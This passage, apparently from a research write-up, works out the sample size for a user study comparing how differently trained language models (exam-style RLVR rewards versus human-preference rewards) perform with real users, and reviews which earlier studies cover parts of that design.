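7.85 × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530 people,

if everyone does one task. Four groups would need about 6,100 people, nearly five times as many as the medical trial.

Several existing studies supply parts of this design. Xie and colleagues came close to the training setup by applying several methods to one model with the same data, but they had no reward based on human taste and no users. The hallucination tax experiments changed an exam reward, but also had no group trained on human preferences and no users. OpenAI's InstructGPT study contrasted academic tasks with customers' requests, but it predates RLVR, and its raters compared finished replies instead of using the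 assistants for their own tasks.

The CollabLLM study changed the reward and tested the resulting models with users, but none of those models had been trained for exams. The medical trial and *ChatBench* also tested models with users, but they compared finished models whose training differed in many ways.
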